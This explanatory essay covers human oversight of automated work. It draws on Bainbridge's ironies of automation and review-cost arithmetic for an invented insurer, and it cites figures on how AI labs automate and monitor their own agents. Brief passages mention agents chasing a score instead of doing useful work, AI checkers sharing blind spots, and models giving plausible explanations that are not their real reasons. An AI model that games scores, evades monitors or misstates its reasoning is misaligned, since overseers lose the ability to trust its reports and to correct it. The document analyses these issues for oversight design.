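# Human oversight and interpretive work in organisations that automate production

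## What people still do when production is automated

Many organisations now use machines to produce what they deliver. Software decides insurance claims, drafts hospital letters and writes other software. People still work in these organisations, but their work is now to read the output and check whether it is right, object when it harms them, and correct it when it is wrong. Engineers and lawmakers mostly discuss this work as human oversight, but oversight is only one part of it.

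### Production, outputs and interpretive work

Production is making what an organisation delivers, such as a decision, a report, a program or a machine part. An output is anything an automated system delivers, including actions, such as sending a payment, as well as text, such as a draft letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes a finer distinction between the output of a model and the decisions and actions of an agent (an AI system that uses other software to work through a task in many steps). This distinction matters in practice because a clerk can throw away a bad draft, but a payment may have left the account before anyone reads about it.

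Interpretive work is the human work of reading, checking, contesting and repairing outputs rather than producing them. Reading means working out what an output means, what it is based on and whether it answers the question asked. Checking means testing the output against evidence or a standard. Reading and checking are separate tasks, since a report can have every figure right and still answer the wrong question. Contesting means challenging an output and demanding reasons or a new decision, usually by someone the output affects. Repairing means correcting a faulty output, undoing its effects and changing what caused it.

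Suppose an office has a system that writes the monthly sales report, a hospital has one that drafts the discharge letter to a patient's family doctor, and a software team has an agent that changes the billing program. People at these places might do the following.

| Task | Office | Hospital | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | An analyst notices that "sales rose 6%" compares with last month, when the board had asked about last year | A doctor sees that the letter takes its list of drugs from the day of admission | An engineer works out which customers' bills the change will affect |
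| Checking | The analyst adds up the ledger again | A pharmacist compares each dose with the ward chart | The engineer runs the new program on old bills with known totals |
| Contesting | A regional manager disputes the ranking of her region | A patient objects that he has never had the allergy in the letter | A customer refuses to pay a bill and asks for the calculation |
| Repairing | The analyst corrects the figure, tells the board and mends the data feed | The doctor corrects the letter, telephones the family doctor and reports the fault | The engineer withdraws the change, refunds customers and adds a test |

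Oversight is the interpretive work of people who have a duty or power to approve, change or stop what a system does. The pharmacist who can hold back the letter exercises oversight, but the patient does not, even though he may be the only person who could know that the recorded allergy is a mistake.

### Bainbridge's argument about leftover tasks

Karl Marx, Hannah Arendt and Gilbert Simondon each had an answer to the question of what machines leave for people to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge put the question to the designers of control rooms and cockpits. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) starts from the tasks that remain after a designer has finished.

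1. The designer thinks of the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates every task that the designer can specify.
2. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not think how to automate. This is "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.
3. The collection comes down to two jobs: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling a more experienced colleague) when it goes wrong.
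4. Taking over is harder than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong by then.
5. Monitoring is harder than it looks, because the operator must watch for rare faults in a system that the organisation installed to outperform the operator.
6. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and makes the difficult parts more difficult.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. Bainbridge supports step 4 partly by noting that skills fade with disuse, and partly by arguing that operators need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching an automatic plant lacks that feel, and has to act on very little information if an alarm leaves no time to develop it.

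For step 5 she cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Step 5 has a deeper difficulty that better alarms would not remove. A computer that follows fully specified rules weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which decisions to accept. Bainbridge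 calls this monitoring an impossible task. She also concludes that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Step 4 carries over only in part to claims, letters and code. Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them, and a discharge letter, unlike a failing reactor, can usually wait twenty minutes. Step 5 carries over better, though "impossible" is too strong when reviewers have evidence of their own. The analyst with the ledger, for example, can check the sales report without being cleverer than the system that wrote it.

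Step 2 also needs qualification. Bainbridge herself mentions reasons for keeping people that are unrelated to a designer's limits: automating a task may cost more than the product justifies, or the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human part in it. In those cases somebody chose which tasks to leave to people. Designers of current AI systems also do not have to specify a task to automate it, because they train the system on examples. This makes it harder than it was in 1983 to predict which tasks will be left to people, and those tasks now change within months.

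### Three positions for the person

An organisation that keeps people alongside an automated system usually puts them in one of three positions.

In the first, known as having a human in the loop, a reviewer employed by the organisation must check and approve each output before it takes effect. The reviewer has a chance to stop any error before it does harm, but the machine can work only as fast as the reviewer. Bainbridge pointed out that if people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even where these are not the most efficient.

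A person can instead be "on the loop", like Bainbridge's operator, watching outputs that take effect unless somebody stops them. This takes less work because the person acts only on exceptions, but it works only if they notice the exception in time to act. An engineer watching an agent edit a test copy of a program has that time, but may not if the agent is deleting customer records.

The remaining position is that of a manager, who decides what the system is for and what it may not do, then reviews error rates, complaints and spending. Some writers call this being "in command". The manager does not routinely see individual outputs, so the position suits very large volumes but works badly for individual cases, because the overall figures can look good while a particular claimant goes without money.

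The positions can exist side by side in the same organisation. A hospital might have a doctor approve every discharge letter, while the only person overseeing the software that sends appointment reminders is a manager who reads the monthly complaints.

### How far the AI companies have automated their own work

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them heavily, and several publish figures on that use. These figures are easy to misread because each measures something different.

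The highest automation figures are for writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

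Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task when it works one level below full autonomy, doing most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. The share of work Claude leads is one of the metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the result and method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

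To get the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Because Anthropic automated part of the measurement in this way, the accuracy of the 26% figure depends on how well Claude assesses its own role in the work.

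The figures of over 90% and 26% are compatible because writing code is different from directing the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Similarly, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

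OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human help. According to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The remaining tasks include both failures and successes that needed human help. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would explain some of the rise.

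In the same report, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring was the first of the two jobs that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people. At OpenAI it is among the things that agents do well, so a person who stays on to monitor there may be overseeing an agent that is itself monitoring the work.

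Anthropic has partly automated the oversight of its own agents. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another checks finished work and, according to IT之家, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection. People review around 50 of those, the ones with the highest priority, so what they see depends on how well the automated systems rank the transcripts.

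People at these companies still take over from the automation, one of Bainbridge's two tasks for the operator. An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so nobody could have followed all of it closely. People also set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Bainbridge's operator had no such job, because the plant's owners had already decided what it would make.

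People also do more checking, at least where right answers are hard to find. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update ageing scientific programs. The agents could update and speed up the programs, but much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results.

### An invented insurer

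AI companies are unusual employers, and their figures don't include the cost of a mistake, so this example uses an invented insurer. Its system decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 400 (4%) wrong, refusing some that the policy covers and paying others that the insurer does not owe. A wrong decision costs $2,000 on average. Having a person check a claim takes 12 minutes and costs $15.

If no one corrects them, the wrong decisions cost $800,000 a week. If the insurer put a reviewer in the first position, approving every claim, the checks would take 2,000 hours and cost $150,000 a week. The insurer's savings would depend on how many of the 400 wrong decisions its reviewers recognise, and on how many of the 9,600 right decisions they change to wrong ones.

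With reviewers in the second position, payments and refusals would go out unless somebody stepped in. The reviewers would need some sign of which claims to open, because the system does not mark its own mistakes. A manager in the third position would see the 4% error rate, or more likely an estimate of it from a sample. That rate would be the same if most of the 400 errors fell on people with one kind of policy, and the manager would discover this only by breaking the rate down by policy type or by listening to the people who complained.

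## Deciding where a person is needed

The insurer's reviewers could check all 10,000 claims a week, some of them, or none. The choice depends first on how much a single check is worth.

### When a check pays

Five quantities determine the value of checking a claim. The error rate p is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate d is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer identifies as wrong, and the false correction rate f is the share of right decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a check. A check pays when

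p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

The first term is the average loss the reviewer prevents, and the second is the average loss the reviewer causes. The rule assumes that a reviewer who recognises a wrong decision also corrects it properly, and that making a right decision wrong causes as much loss as leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 1% of right ones. With 4% of decisions wrong and $2,000 at stake in each, a check prevents $48.00 of loss on average and causes $19.20, for a net benefit of $28.80. After subtracting the $15 cost of the check, the insurer gains $13.80 per claim, or $138,000 a week if reviewers check all 10,000 claims. They would correct 240 of the 400 wrong decisions and change 96 right ones to wrong, leaving 256 wrong.

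If the system improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, a check prevents $6.00 of loss and causes $19.90, a net loss of $13.90 before the reviewer's pay. Without review, 50 wrong decisions a week remain. Full review would cost the insurer $150,000 a week and raise that number to about 120, because reviewers would correct 30 wrong decisions but change about 100 right ones to wrong.

The break-even error rate is (c/L + f) ÷ (d + f), which is about 2.9% here. Below about 1.6%, checks would do more harm than good even if they were free. At a 4% error rate, full review costs more than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than about 43% of wrong decisions. Using the same 60% catch rate for both systems probably overstates the benefit of reviewing the better one, since people find it hard to stay alert for rare faults, as Bainbridge pointed out.

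The stakes also differ from claim to claim. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule, in which review is worthwhile if the probability of a correct answer is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every case. For the insurer, a claim with $200 at stake is worth checking only if the chance of error is above about 14%, and one with $20,000 at stake only if it is above about 1.8%.

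### Full, risk-based and sampled review

Some claims are also more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the insurer can use the size of a claim, the type of policy and missing documents to pick out 2,000 claims that contain 300 of the 400 errors. The table compares checking those claims with the alternatives, using the same catch rate and costs throughout.

| What reviewers check | Weekly cost of checks | Wrong decisions left | Weekly gain over no review |
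|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 400 | $0 |
| All 10,000 claims | $150,000 | 256 | $138,000 |
| The 2,000 riskiest claims | $30,000 | 237 | $296,000 |
| A random 500 claims | $7,500 | 393 | $6,900 |
| 2,000 claims the system escalates, if its confidence is uninformative | $30,000 | 371 | $27,600 |

Checking only the riskiest claims leaves fewer wrong decisions than checking every claim, and costs a fifth as much. Only 1.25% of the decisions on the other 8,000 claims are wrong, so reviewers would introduce more errors there than they corrected.

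When the insurer checks by risk, nobody looks at those 8,000 claims, and 100 of them are wrong. If it builds its risk score from known errors, it will miss new kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, staff review only the cases that an AI system flags, and in another they also do ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 that met it with both kinds of review. These percentages exclude types of error that the AI cannot detect.

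Random sampling corrects very few errors, but it lets the insurer estimate how often decisions are wrong among the claims nobody thought risky. A sample of 500 would contain about 20 wrong decisions, and chance alone could move the estimated error rate by about 1.7 percentage points either way. The sample's auditors also need to be more careful than ordinary reviewers. Ordinary reviewers would mark about 17 decisions as wrong, and five of those would be right.

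An organisation can also use sampling to decide when to stop checking, but one good week is not enough evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, an auditor needs roughly three divided by that threshold in audits, all without an error. For the insurer's break-even rate of 2.9%, that means 103 error-free audits in a row. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would still fail this test about 40% of the time, so a larger sample that tolerates a few errors would be more practical.

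The insurer could instead have the system state its confidence in each decision, and send the least confident decisions to a person. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review this saves. He tested four AI models on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. He used half the cases to set a confidence threshold, aiming to keep errors that escape review to 1% of the output, and tested the threshold on the other half.

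- When the tool stated no confidence, people had to review 100% of its output.
- When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to review 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.
- When it also checked its own work in a second pass, they had to review 44%, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20. This took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool.

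The 100% figure assumes that reviewers have nothing else to sort by, but the insurer knows the size and type of every claim. Ahuja treats the second pass as the one setup that exceeds the error limit, but a difference of one configuration in 20 is weak evidence for that.

Escalation fails when the system is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On summaries of real company filings, Ahuja scored the confidence signal at 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Using a signal like that to pick 2,000 claims for escalation is little better than picking them at random, as the last row of the table shows. The insurer would do better to use its own risk score as well as the system's confidence, and to keep a small random sample of claims to test both.

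### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model of verification costs

The same question arises across a whole economy, where some tasks are cheap to check and others are almost impossible. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

- Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
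- Cost to verify = verifier's wage × feedback delay ÷ verifier's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the true outcome. It lasts milliseconds for a compilation error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, not only the minutes spent checking, because the verifier is answerable for the result in the meantime.

A task is cheap to automate if a machine can do it for less than the human wage. It is affordable to verify if verifying it costs less than the organisation's verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two tests sort tasks into four zones.

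| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone, such as code with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as a long-term business strategy written by AI |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone, such as mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as mentoring a colleague |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the proportion of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the proportion that are affordable to verify.

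The gap can mislead because it is a net figure. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate and 60 are affordable to verify, but only 40 are both. The gap is zero, yet 20 tasks are in the runaway risk zone because they are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the size of that zone drives the danger.

#### What they derive and what they assume

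These definitions imply that the share of tasks that are cheap to automate approaches 100% as computing power grows without limit, but that the verifiable share can never exceed the share people can afford to verify. Human verification therefore eventually limits how much automated work anyone can rely on. A bigger budget, more experienced verifiers or faster feedback would raise that limit.

The proofs are short, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not affect the cost to verify. Human verification stays slow in the model because better AI does not directly speed it up. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that can shorten the feedback delay or help verifiers get more from their experience, but in the model these tools do not improve as AI improves. MIT Sloan's summary, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s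 the role of humans?* (2026), describes checking time as "fixed by biology", which is a stronger claim than the model supports.

Verification may not have to stay slow. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) treats verification as the cost of defending an output well enough for an organisation to act on it. That cost may be high because the work needs expert judgement, or only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools. In the second case, the cost should fall as the tools improve.

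Catalini and colleagues consider letting AI check AI, which would make verification cheaper as computing power grows. They argue that this creates false confidence, because the checking system may have the same blind spots as the system that produced the work. Their model represents this with a penalty, which they assume is much larger than one but do not estimate. If the penalty were small, AI checkers could keep verification cheap as automation spread, so the argument depends on how often AI checkers miss the same errors as the systems they check.

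They also assume that automation reduces the routine work through which junior staff gain the experience needed to verify, which makes verification more expensive over time.

The zones also ignore how often the system is wrong, which matters for the insurer. If the verification budget is what a check is worth, the budget is $28.80 per claim at a 4% error rate, so a $15 check is affordable. At 0.5%, a check has negative value, so an improvement in the system moves the same claims into the runaway risk zone. That zone therefore contains both dangerous tasks and tasks that a machine does too well to be worth checking, and an organisation needs to know the error rate to tell them apart.

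Researchers also disagree about whether firms will spend enough on verification. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes verifies too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for verification to stop AI agents from chasing a score instead of doing useful work, and finds that they do not necessarily buy too little. If the amount of AI is fixed and there is no risk common to all firms, cutting verification slightly everywhere would raise welfare. But moving some spending from AI capacity to verification would also raise welfare, so owners in that model buy too much AI for the amount of checking they do.

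*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) instead sorts tasks by how new they are and whether a machine can check the answer. Routine bug fixes need almost no human effort. A standard report is also routine, but somebody has to review it because no automatic test can establish that it is right. A new algorithm with a good set of tests needs a person mainly to specify what it should do, because tests can reject wrong answers but not supply the right one. Frontier research needs people both to specify the work and to review it. This grid is more helpful than the four zones for deciding whether a person should work before the machine or after it.

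### When reviewers choose how hard to check

In practice, reviewers decide how closely to look, although the insurer's rule and the four zones both treat checking as something the organisation controls. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. The worker weighs the rewards of success against their own effort, while the employer typically has more to lose from failure and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

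In the basic model, the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight change in the worker's ability or the AI's accuracy can therefore cause an abrupt switch from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. If the downside of delegating grows with the amount delegated, the switch becomes gradual.

Better AI can therefore produce worse results, even when nobody is irrational or misjudges the AI. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose a worker is poor at checking, and doing the task by hand takes them 1 unit of effort. Delegating without checking would save that effort but lose the worker 1.4 units in expected rewards, so they do the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 units, and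 the worker delegates. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1.3 units in expected rewards. The employer saves only 0.3 units in return, because it bears 30% of the worker's effort in these settings.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% when working with AI, which took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. These results are consistent with a weak verifier who delegates too much, but the difference between working alone and with AI is only two cases, and Huang and colleagues say that the exercise does not validate the model.

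Reviewers who judge the error rate correctly can also cancel out an improvement in the AI's accuracy by checking less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each minute has the same chance of finding a remaining error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the best policy is to check until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% of drafts to 1%, checking time falls from about 12 minutes to under one, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at about 0.85%. Under other search patterns, that share would not stay exactly constant.

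In the same model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true level saves about 12 minutes a task, but the organisation loses about 34 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. This applies when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong.

The insurer should therefore expect its 60% catch rate to change with pay, workload and what it tells reviewers about the system. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes workers more likely to check what they delegate. But a manager can see how long a reviewer spends on a claim more easily than how carefully they check it, so such a reward could also encourage reviewers to keep claims open for longer.

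### Checking the end of a chain

Handling an insurance claim involves extracting the facts, deciding whether the policy covers them, calculating the payment and writing the letter. The organisation must decide which of these steps need a person, as well as which claims to check.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A firm can have a person do each step, have AI do it and a person check the result, or have AI do several steps in a row and a person check only the last. In the last case, the AI must succeed at every step, and if the final check fails, the worker runs the whole chain again.

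They give an example with three steps, where the times are in arbitrary units.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person does steps 1 and 2 and AI does step 3, which takes 35.4 units of the worker's time. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, an attempt succeeds 25.65% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9). Each attempt takes 4 units, so the expected total is 4 ÷ 0.2565, or 15.6. The second approach takes much less time even though the AI is bad at step 2, because nobody has to do step 1 by hand or check it.

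This relies on the final check catching every failure, wherever in the chain it began. If the person at the end caught only 60% of failures, as the insurer's reviewers did, about 54% of the results they accepted would be faulty. If AI did only step 3, about 4% would be. Errors from early steps may also be harder to see at the end. For example, a system that misreads the date of a flood can produce a clear and consistent letter that refuses the claim for the wrong reason. Demirer and colleagues note that checking a longer chain might take more time, and that chaining still saves work if the extra checking takes less work than doing the added step separately. They do not consider checks that miss failures.

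The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, two of four steps suit AI. When these alternate with the other two, it is cheaper to do all four by hand. When they are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the firm automates them. Data on AI use fit this pattern. AI tends to carry out runs of neighbouring steps, and the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. Demirer and colleagues used a language model to order the steps for some of the data, but they found similar results for business processes that practitioners had ordered. The data do not show whether anyone properly checks the end of these runs.

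*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a related theory, in which automating some of a worker's tasks leaves more time for the rest. It treats a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one badly reduces the value of all the others. Imas works through the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker with h hours and n equal tasks spends h/n hours on each, and h/(n − k) after the firm automates k of them. With four tasks, automating one gives the worker a third more time for each of the other three. Total output then rises as long as the machine does its task at least 42% as well as the worker did.

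*The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine sorting and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses. The argument supports automating the routine parts of a job to give people more time for the tasks that limit its quality. It applies less well to checking because, in the model, quality rises in proportion to time, but a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in 12 minutes can't catch 120% in 24.

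*Workflows and Automation* suggests a reason to leave people some production work as well. In its model, workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because doing one task can make them better at related ones. A claims reviewer who still decides some claims from scratch may be better at noticing the system's bad decisions.

### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

An organisation may want a person involved even if it would not reduce the number of errors.

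One reason is liability, since somebody has to answer for a wrong decision. Organisations will spend more on checking if they may have to pay for mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, argues that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), argues that an AI output is only a draft where somebody is accountable for the outcome. His example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing citations that AI had invented. The firm's own review missed the errors, and opposing counsel found them.

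An insurer can be liable without having a person read each claim. It can set money aside for mistakes or insure against them, as it already does for its staff's mistakes. Liability is a good reason to make somebody responsible for the system, but it justifies reviewing every decision only where the law requires it or the reviews prevent enough losses.

A person may also be needed to make a decision legitimate to those it affects. A family whose claim fails may accept the refusal more readily from someone who has listened to them and has the power to change it, even if the system would have reached the same decision. A reviewer who approves hundreds of refusals a day without speaking to anybody does not give families that hearing. People who are owed money may prefer a fast automated payment. Legitimacy is therefore a reason to put people where claimants can reach them, mainly at refusals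 and appeals.

The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what a right decision is. Suppose a policy covers theft if the owner took "reasonable care", and the stolen bicycle was locked to a wooden fence. The insurer can't calculate an error rate for such claims until it decides what counts as reasonable. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* observes that organisations allocate authority and settle conflicts as well as process information, and that AI might help with this without being able to replace the people who do it.

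Once the insurer has settled the standard, a system can often apply it more consistently than a roomful of reviewers, but new cases will keep revealing gaps in it. The standard can also contain mistakes. Ahuja found that one of his own answer keys was wrong and that two models had lost marks for correct answers. All his automatic checks had passed, and he found the mistake only because a result looked implausible. The insurer needs people to set the standard and to look at cases that seem odd under it, but not to apply it to every bicycle.

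### The case for removing the person

The strongest argument for removing reviewers is the insurer's own arithmetic. At a 0.5% error rate, reviewers who change 1% of correct decisions to wrong ones do more harm than good, however much money is at stake, because a larger loss increases both the harm they do and the harm they prevent. Even if reviewers never changed a correct decision, a $15 check would save only $6.

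The insurer can respond by changing how it reviews claims. If it required a second person to confirm every correction, and this cut the false correction rate to 0.1% without lowering the catch rate, checks would be worth their cost on claims with more than about $7,500 at stake. The 0.5% error rate is also an average, and some kinds of claim may have a much higher rate. But for ordinary claims whose error rate is really this low, the argument is correct, and the insurer should stop reviewing them one by one.

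Reviewers may also be there mainly to take the blame. The calculation assumes a 12-minute check for each claim, which allows only 40 checks in an eight-hour day. If the insurer expects a reviewer to approve 300 claims a day, the reviewer's signature suggests care that nobody has taken. The insurer could remove the reviewer, or give them fewer claims and the authority to reject them. Keeping a reviewer without time or authority makes little sense, because the insurer pays for a check it doesn't get.

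Review also delays payment, which matters to someone with a flooded house. The insurer could avoid this delay for approved claims by paying them straightaway and having a person read only the refusals before they go out. Some wrong payments would get through, and the insurer would have to decide whether the money was worth recovering. The calculation above uses a loss of $2,000 for both wrong payments and wrong refusals, but a family that wrongly goes without a repair may lose far more than an insurer that wrongly pays for one.

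## Reading what a system has produced

The insurer's 12-minute check includes the time a reviewer spends working out what the system decided and why. Reviewers have to do this before testing an output, because if they misunderstand it, they will test the wrong thing, however careful they are.

### One refused claim

Suppose the system refuses a claim for $6,000 of water damage to a kitchen. Its full output is: "Claim refused. The plumber found long-standing corrosion in the pipe under the sink. The policy excludes damage from gradual leaks." The reviewer also has the claim file and a record of what the system received. She reads the refusal in four steps.

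1. **What does it claim?** The output makes one statement about the pipe and one about the policy. The refusal also depends on something unstated, that the water escaped gradually.
2. **What does it rest on?** The record shows that the system had the claim form, the policy and the first page of the plumber's report. Its instructions were to look for an exclusion that fits the cause of the damage.
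3. **What does it leave out?** The report has a second page, where the plumber wrote that the pipe burst overnight. The policy also has a clause covering sudden escapes of water, which a search for exclusions would pass over.
4. **Does it answer the insurer's question?** The insurer needed to know whether it owed this customer money for the kitchen. The system worked out whether an exclusion could apply to a corroded pipe.

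Both statements in the output are true, so a reviewer who only tested them one by one would approve the refusal. A reviewer who reads them together knows to check when the damage happened, which she can do by phoning the plumber or looking at the photographs. The refusal may still be correct, since the pipe may have dripped for months before it burst.

In practice the steps overlap. After finding the second page, the reviewer returns to the first step, because the unstated assumption about a gradual leak now looks doubtful. Omissions are the hardest to notice because nothing in the text marks them. She has to know what a file like this normally contains, which people usually learn by handling such files themselves.

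### Zuboff's mills and offices

Shoshana Zuboff studied what happens to that kind of knowledge when a computer comes between people and their work. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on field studies of recently computerised workplaces, including paper mills and offices. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* reconstructs the book's theory with the help of several independent readers.

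Zuboff distinguished automating, in which a computer carries out an action that a person used to perform, from "informating", in which it also produces information that reveals aspects of the work nobody could see before. For example, a mill's control system might adjust a valve and also keep a minute-by-minute record of temperature and flow. Zuboff argued that some informating happens even if managers plan only to automate, but that managers choose whether workers can learn from the record.

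Mill workers had judged the pulp partly by its feel and smell. After computerisation they had to judge it from data on a screen, and many felt as if they had lost their senses. Operators also mistrusted the data. They now needed what Zuboff called intellective skill, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. When a number rises, an operator has to remember what the sensor measures, work out what in the process could have caused the rise, and consider which other numbers should have moved if that explanation is right. In such work, she wrote, "meaning is not a given value; rather, it must be constructed". Operators often had to construct it together by pooling their interpretations. Zuboff attributed one case of disappointing performance to operators' failure to explore the data, though they had made no particular mistake.

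Office clerks also began working through screens, but their jobs did not become more intellectually demanding, because managers and designers had chosen to emphasise automation. The clerks needed sustained concentration but less knowledge of the task. Reading a screen evidently doesn't build intellective skill unless the job gives people a reason to interpret what they see.

Zuboff's earlier field paper, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), has examples closer to the insurer. A bank's regional auditor no longer visited branches to talk to people and examine the books. He found some checks quicker, but said that with only numbers in front of him, he had to build a mental picture of how the system worked. A data analyst who did not trust the bank's system repeated its calculations by hand, so her reports took almost twice as long. At a chain of discount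 stores, bill collectors entered work they had not done to keep up with the computer. Their managers saw high productivity figures that did not match monthly revenues, and could interpret the figures only by comparing them with something outside the system.

Zuboff concluded that people struggle to challenge information if they don't know how it was generated, especially if they have no experience to compare it with. Her evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it cannot show how common these problems were. It also comes mostly from people who had done the work before the computer arrived. A claims reviewer hired today may never have decided a claim from scratch. One bank manager was already complaining to Zuboff that new staff did not understand the business because they had never seen the manual procedures.

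A language model may explain a decision in a plausible, well-written way without giving the actual reasons for it. The mills did not have this difficulty, because even an inaccurate temperature reading normally depends on the temperature.

### How developers oversee software agents

Software developers face this difficulty every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write code. The developers described four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before there is any output to read.

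| Oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult | How some reduced the effort |
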